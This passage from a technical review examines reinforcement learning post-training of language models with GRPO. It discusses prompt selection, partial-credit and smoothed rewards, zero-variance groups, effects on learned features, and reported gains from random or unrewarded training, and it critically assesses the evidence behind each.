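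Another method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, predicts each question's success rate and selects questions near a target difficulty. It scored below plain GRPO on four of the five models in the table. On the fifth, its average reward was closer to one half than Goldilocks's, but it produced more zero-variance groups. An average of one half can come from mixing very easy and very hard questions, none of which is useful. All these experiments used maths problems and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

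### Credit for partly right answers

Neither filtering nor selection provides a learning signal on a prompt the model always fails. Such a prompt becomes useful only if training on other prompts raises the model's success rate on it. A denser reward can help directly if some of the model's failures are closer to correct than others.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much initial success a right-or-wrong reward needs. They rewarded four models for producing a particular film quotation and measured how often each did so before and after training:

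| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

They then gave Qwen3-1.7B partial credit based on how few letters it would have to change to get the quotation right, and its rate of exact matches rose to nearly 50 per cent. But a version of the model that could already produce the quotation fairly often ended up with fewer exact matches under partial credit than under the strict reward, probably because near misses already received so much credit.

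A similar test used one problem from AIME 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9 per cent of the time. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2 per cent. Training with credit for five intermediate results, which a second language model checked, raised it to 92.2 per cent. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new behaviour if the reward is dense and accurate. But the model could already solve the problem occasionally before this training. A version they had first trained not to give the answer never solved the problem under either reward, though it learned some of the intermediate steps with partial credit. They also tested the model on the same problem they had trained it on, so the experiment does not show whether the skill transfers to other problems.

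Long documents pose the same difficulty, because a model may have to find and combine several passages to answer a question. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, proved that if only the final answer earns a reward, the gradient for selecting one passage is limited by the probability that the model has also selected the others that make it useful. If a question needs four passages and the model finds each independently with probability 0.1, then for any one passage, the model finds all three of the others in only one in a thousand attempts on average.

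Their remedy is to have the model list the passages it relies on before it answers, and to reward the list as well. The list's score F combines the share of needed passages it includes with the share of its passages that are needed. Rewarding only the first share would encourage the model to list everything. The extra reward is

0.1F + 0.9 × (answer reward) × F

A perfect list of passages earns 0.1 if the answer is wrong and adds 1 to the answer reward if it is right. The model therefore gets some reward for the passages alone, but most of the reward still depends on answering correctly. With this reward, a model with 14 billion parameters averaged 88.9 per cent on RULER-QA, a test of questions about long texts, compared with 73.2 per cent with the answer reward alone. To use it, however, Chen and colleagues needed 46,000 questions with the relevant passages marked, which they produced and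 checked with a much larger language model.

When the answer is a number, partial credit needs no such annotation. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, trained models to estimate distances and sizes from images with the reward

2/(1 + exp(ke))

where e is the squared error and k rises from 1 to 100 during training. An estimate that is off by 0.2 earns 0.98 at k = 1 but only 0.04 at k = 100. The reward is lenient while the model is still inaccurate and ends up close to right-or-wrong. Jiao and colleagues also multiply each advantage by a power of this reward. That cannot revive a group with equal rewards, since its advantages are zero, so any signal in such groups has to come from the smoother reward.

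EP-GRPO compares the model with its original version, so it needs no new reward. If all the answers to a prompt are right, it reinforces the tokens for which the model's confidence has grown most since training began. If all are wrong, it penalises those tokens. The method raised average accuracy on five maths tests from 18.1 to 22.9 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 27.1 to 30.3 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also changes how much weight tokens get in groups with both right and wrong answers, so its handling of zero-variance groups may account for only part of the gain.

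### What equal rewards do to the features

In a value network, zero rewards still produce a training signal, because temporal-difference learning pulls every estimate towards zero and can shrink the features too. GRPO has no value network and sets no target for the features. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, the reward part of the gradient is exactly zero, so it doesn't push the features of different texts together.

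What remains is the penalty for leaving the original model. For each token, let q be the probability the original model gives it, divided by the probability the current model gives it. The penalty is proportional to

q − log q − 1

If the two probabilities are equal, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the current model has doubled a token's probability, q is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19. The penalty pulls the model back towards its original version, whose features already distinguish many texts because it learned them by predicting text. DAPO drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the original anyway. Without the penalty, a zero-variance group contributes no gradient.

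Equal rewards could still damage features in other set-ups, such as a language model trained with PPO, whose value network would have to fit the same return for every text. If that network shared layers with the policy, the policy's features might deteriorate too, as they did in Gravitar.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* comes closest to directly measuring features in a GRPO-trained model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on one layer of a model that had learned from the full dataset, then applied it unchanged to models trained on only easy, only medium or only hard problems.

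The researchers compared training on easy, medium and hard problems, looking for features that became more strongly associated with reasoning words in only one of the three cases. They found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium ones and 35 for hard ones. Training on hard problems also weakened many existing reasoning features and strengthened some tied to superficial patterns, such as the letters that label points in geometry. Hard problems that the model occasionally solved therefore changed its features a great deal.

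For the main comparison, the researchers left out prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. When they checked such prompts separately, they found that the penalty dominated the updates. They tracked which features responded to reasoning, but this doesn't measure feature rank or show whether the features of different texts were becoming more alike. The argument that collapse doesn't occur under equal rewards therefore rests mainly on the form of the GRPO update.

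### Gains from random rewards and from no rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that a Qwen model got better at maths when it trained on random rewards. Random rewards are uninformative, but they differ within almost every group, so GRPO calculates non-zero advantages and changes the model. Because these advantages are unrelated to the answers, the changes should cancel out over many groups.

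Clay and colleagues suggest that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so these receive the most reward by chance. If the prompts are all maths problems and the likely answers are mostly right, the model becomes more consistent and more accurate. This explanation is incomplete because subtracting the group's average reward means that likely answers also receive the most penalties.

The limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round of training may make random changes favour what the model already tends to write. *DAPO* points out that with the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1.

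To test how the choice of prompts affects the results, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. With 100 maths prompts, the model's accuracy rose on two maths tests. With 10,000 varied prompts from real chats, its accuracy barely changed on one test and fell on the other. OLMo 3, a model whose maths scores don't benefit from random rewards, got worse with both sets of prompts. With the 100 maths prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions declined little. With the 10,000 varied prompts, its GSM8K accuracy, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions all collapsed.

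These results fit the view that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, which helps only if those tendencies are good. But the narrow set differed from the broad one in size as well as topic. The model trained on each of the narrow set's 100 prompts far more often, so the experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of topic.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, included a training phase without rewards. In this phase, the model answers questions, nobody checks the answers, and every advantage is set to 1. This is closer to REINFORCE with a constant return and no baseline, which moves the policy at random, than to GRPO with a constant reward, which would make every advantage 0. They compare their results with experiments in which rats explored a maze without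 food and later found the food quickly.

Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 9.4 to 22.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 49.0 to 52.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers prove that such training cannot make the model worse than the original, but the proof assumes most of what needs explaining, that the answers the model has come to favour are the better ones. The largest gain was Llama's on GSM8K, from 23.0 to 64.4 per cent. Since the model was never told which answers were right, it may mainly have become more consistent at using methods it already knew, or at giving answers in a form the checking program could read.

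On a test of locating text and icons on a screen, the unrewarded phase raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 62.2 to 71.8 per cent but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 78.4 to 77.3. When ordinary rewarded training followed the unrewarded phase, average maths scores were 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than with rewarded training alone. Xiong and colleagues reported the best average each model reached on the test problems, and two of the six tests appear to have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of this size are weak evidence that the unrewarded phase has a lasting benefit.
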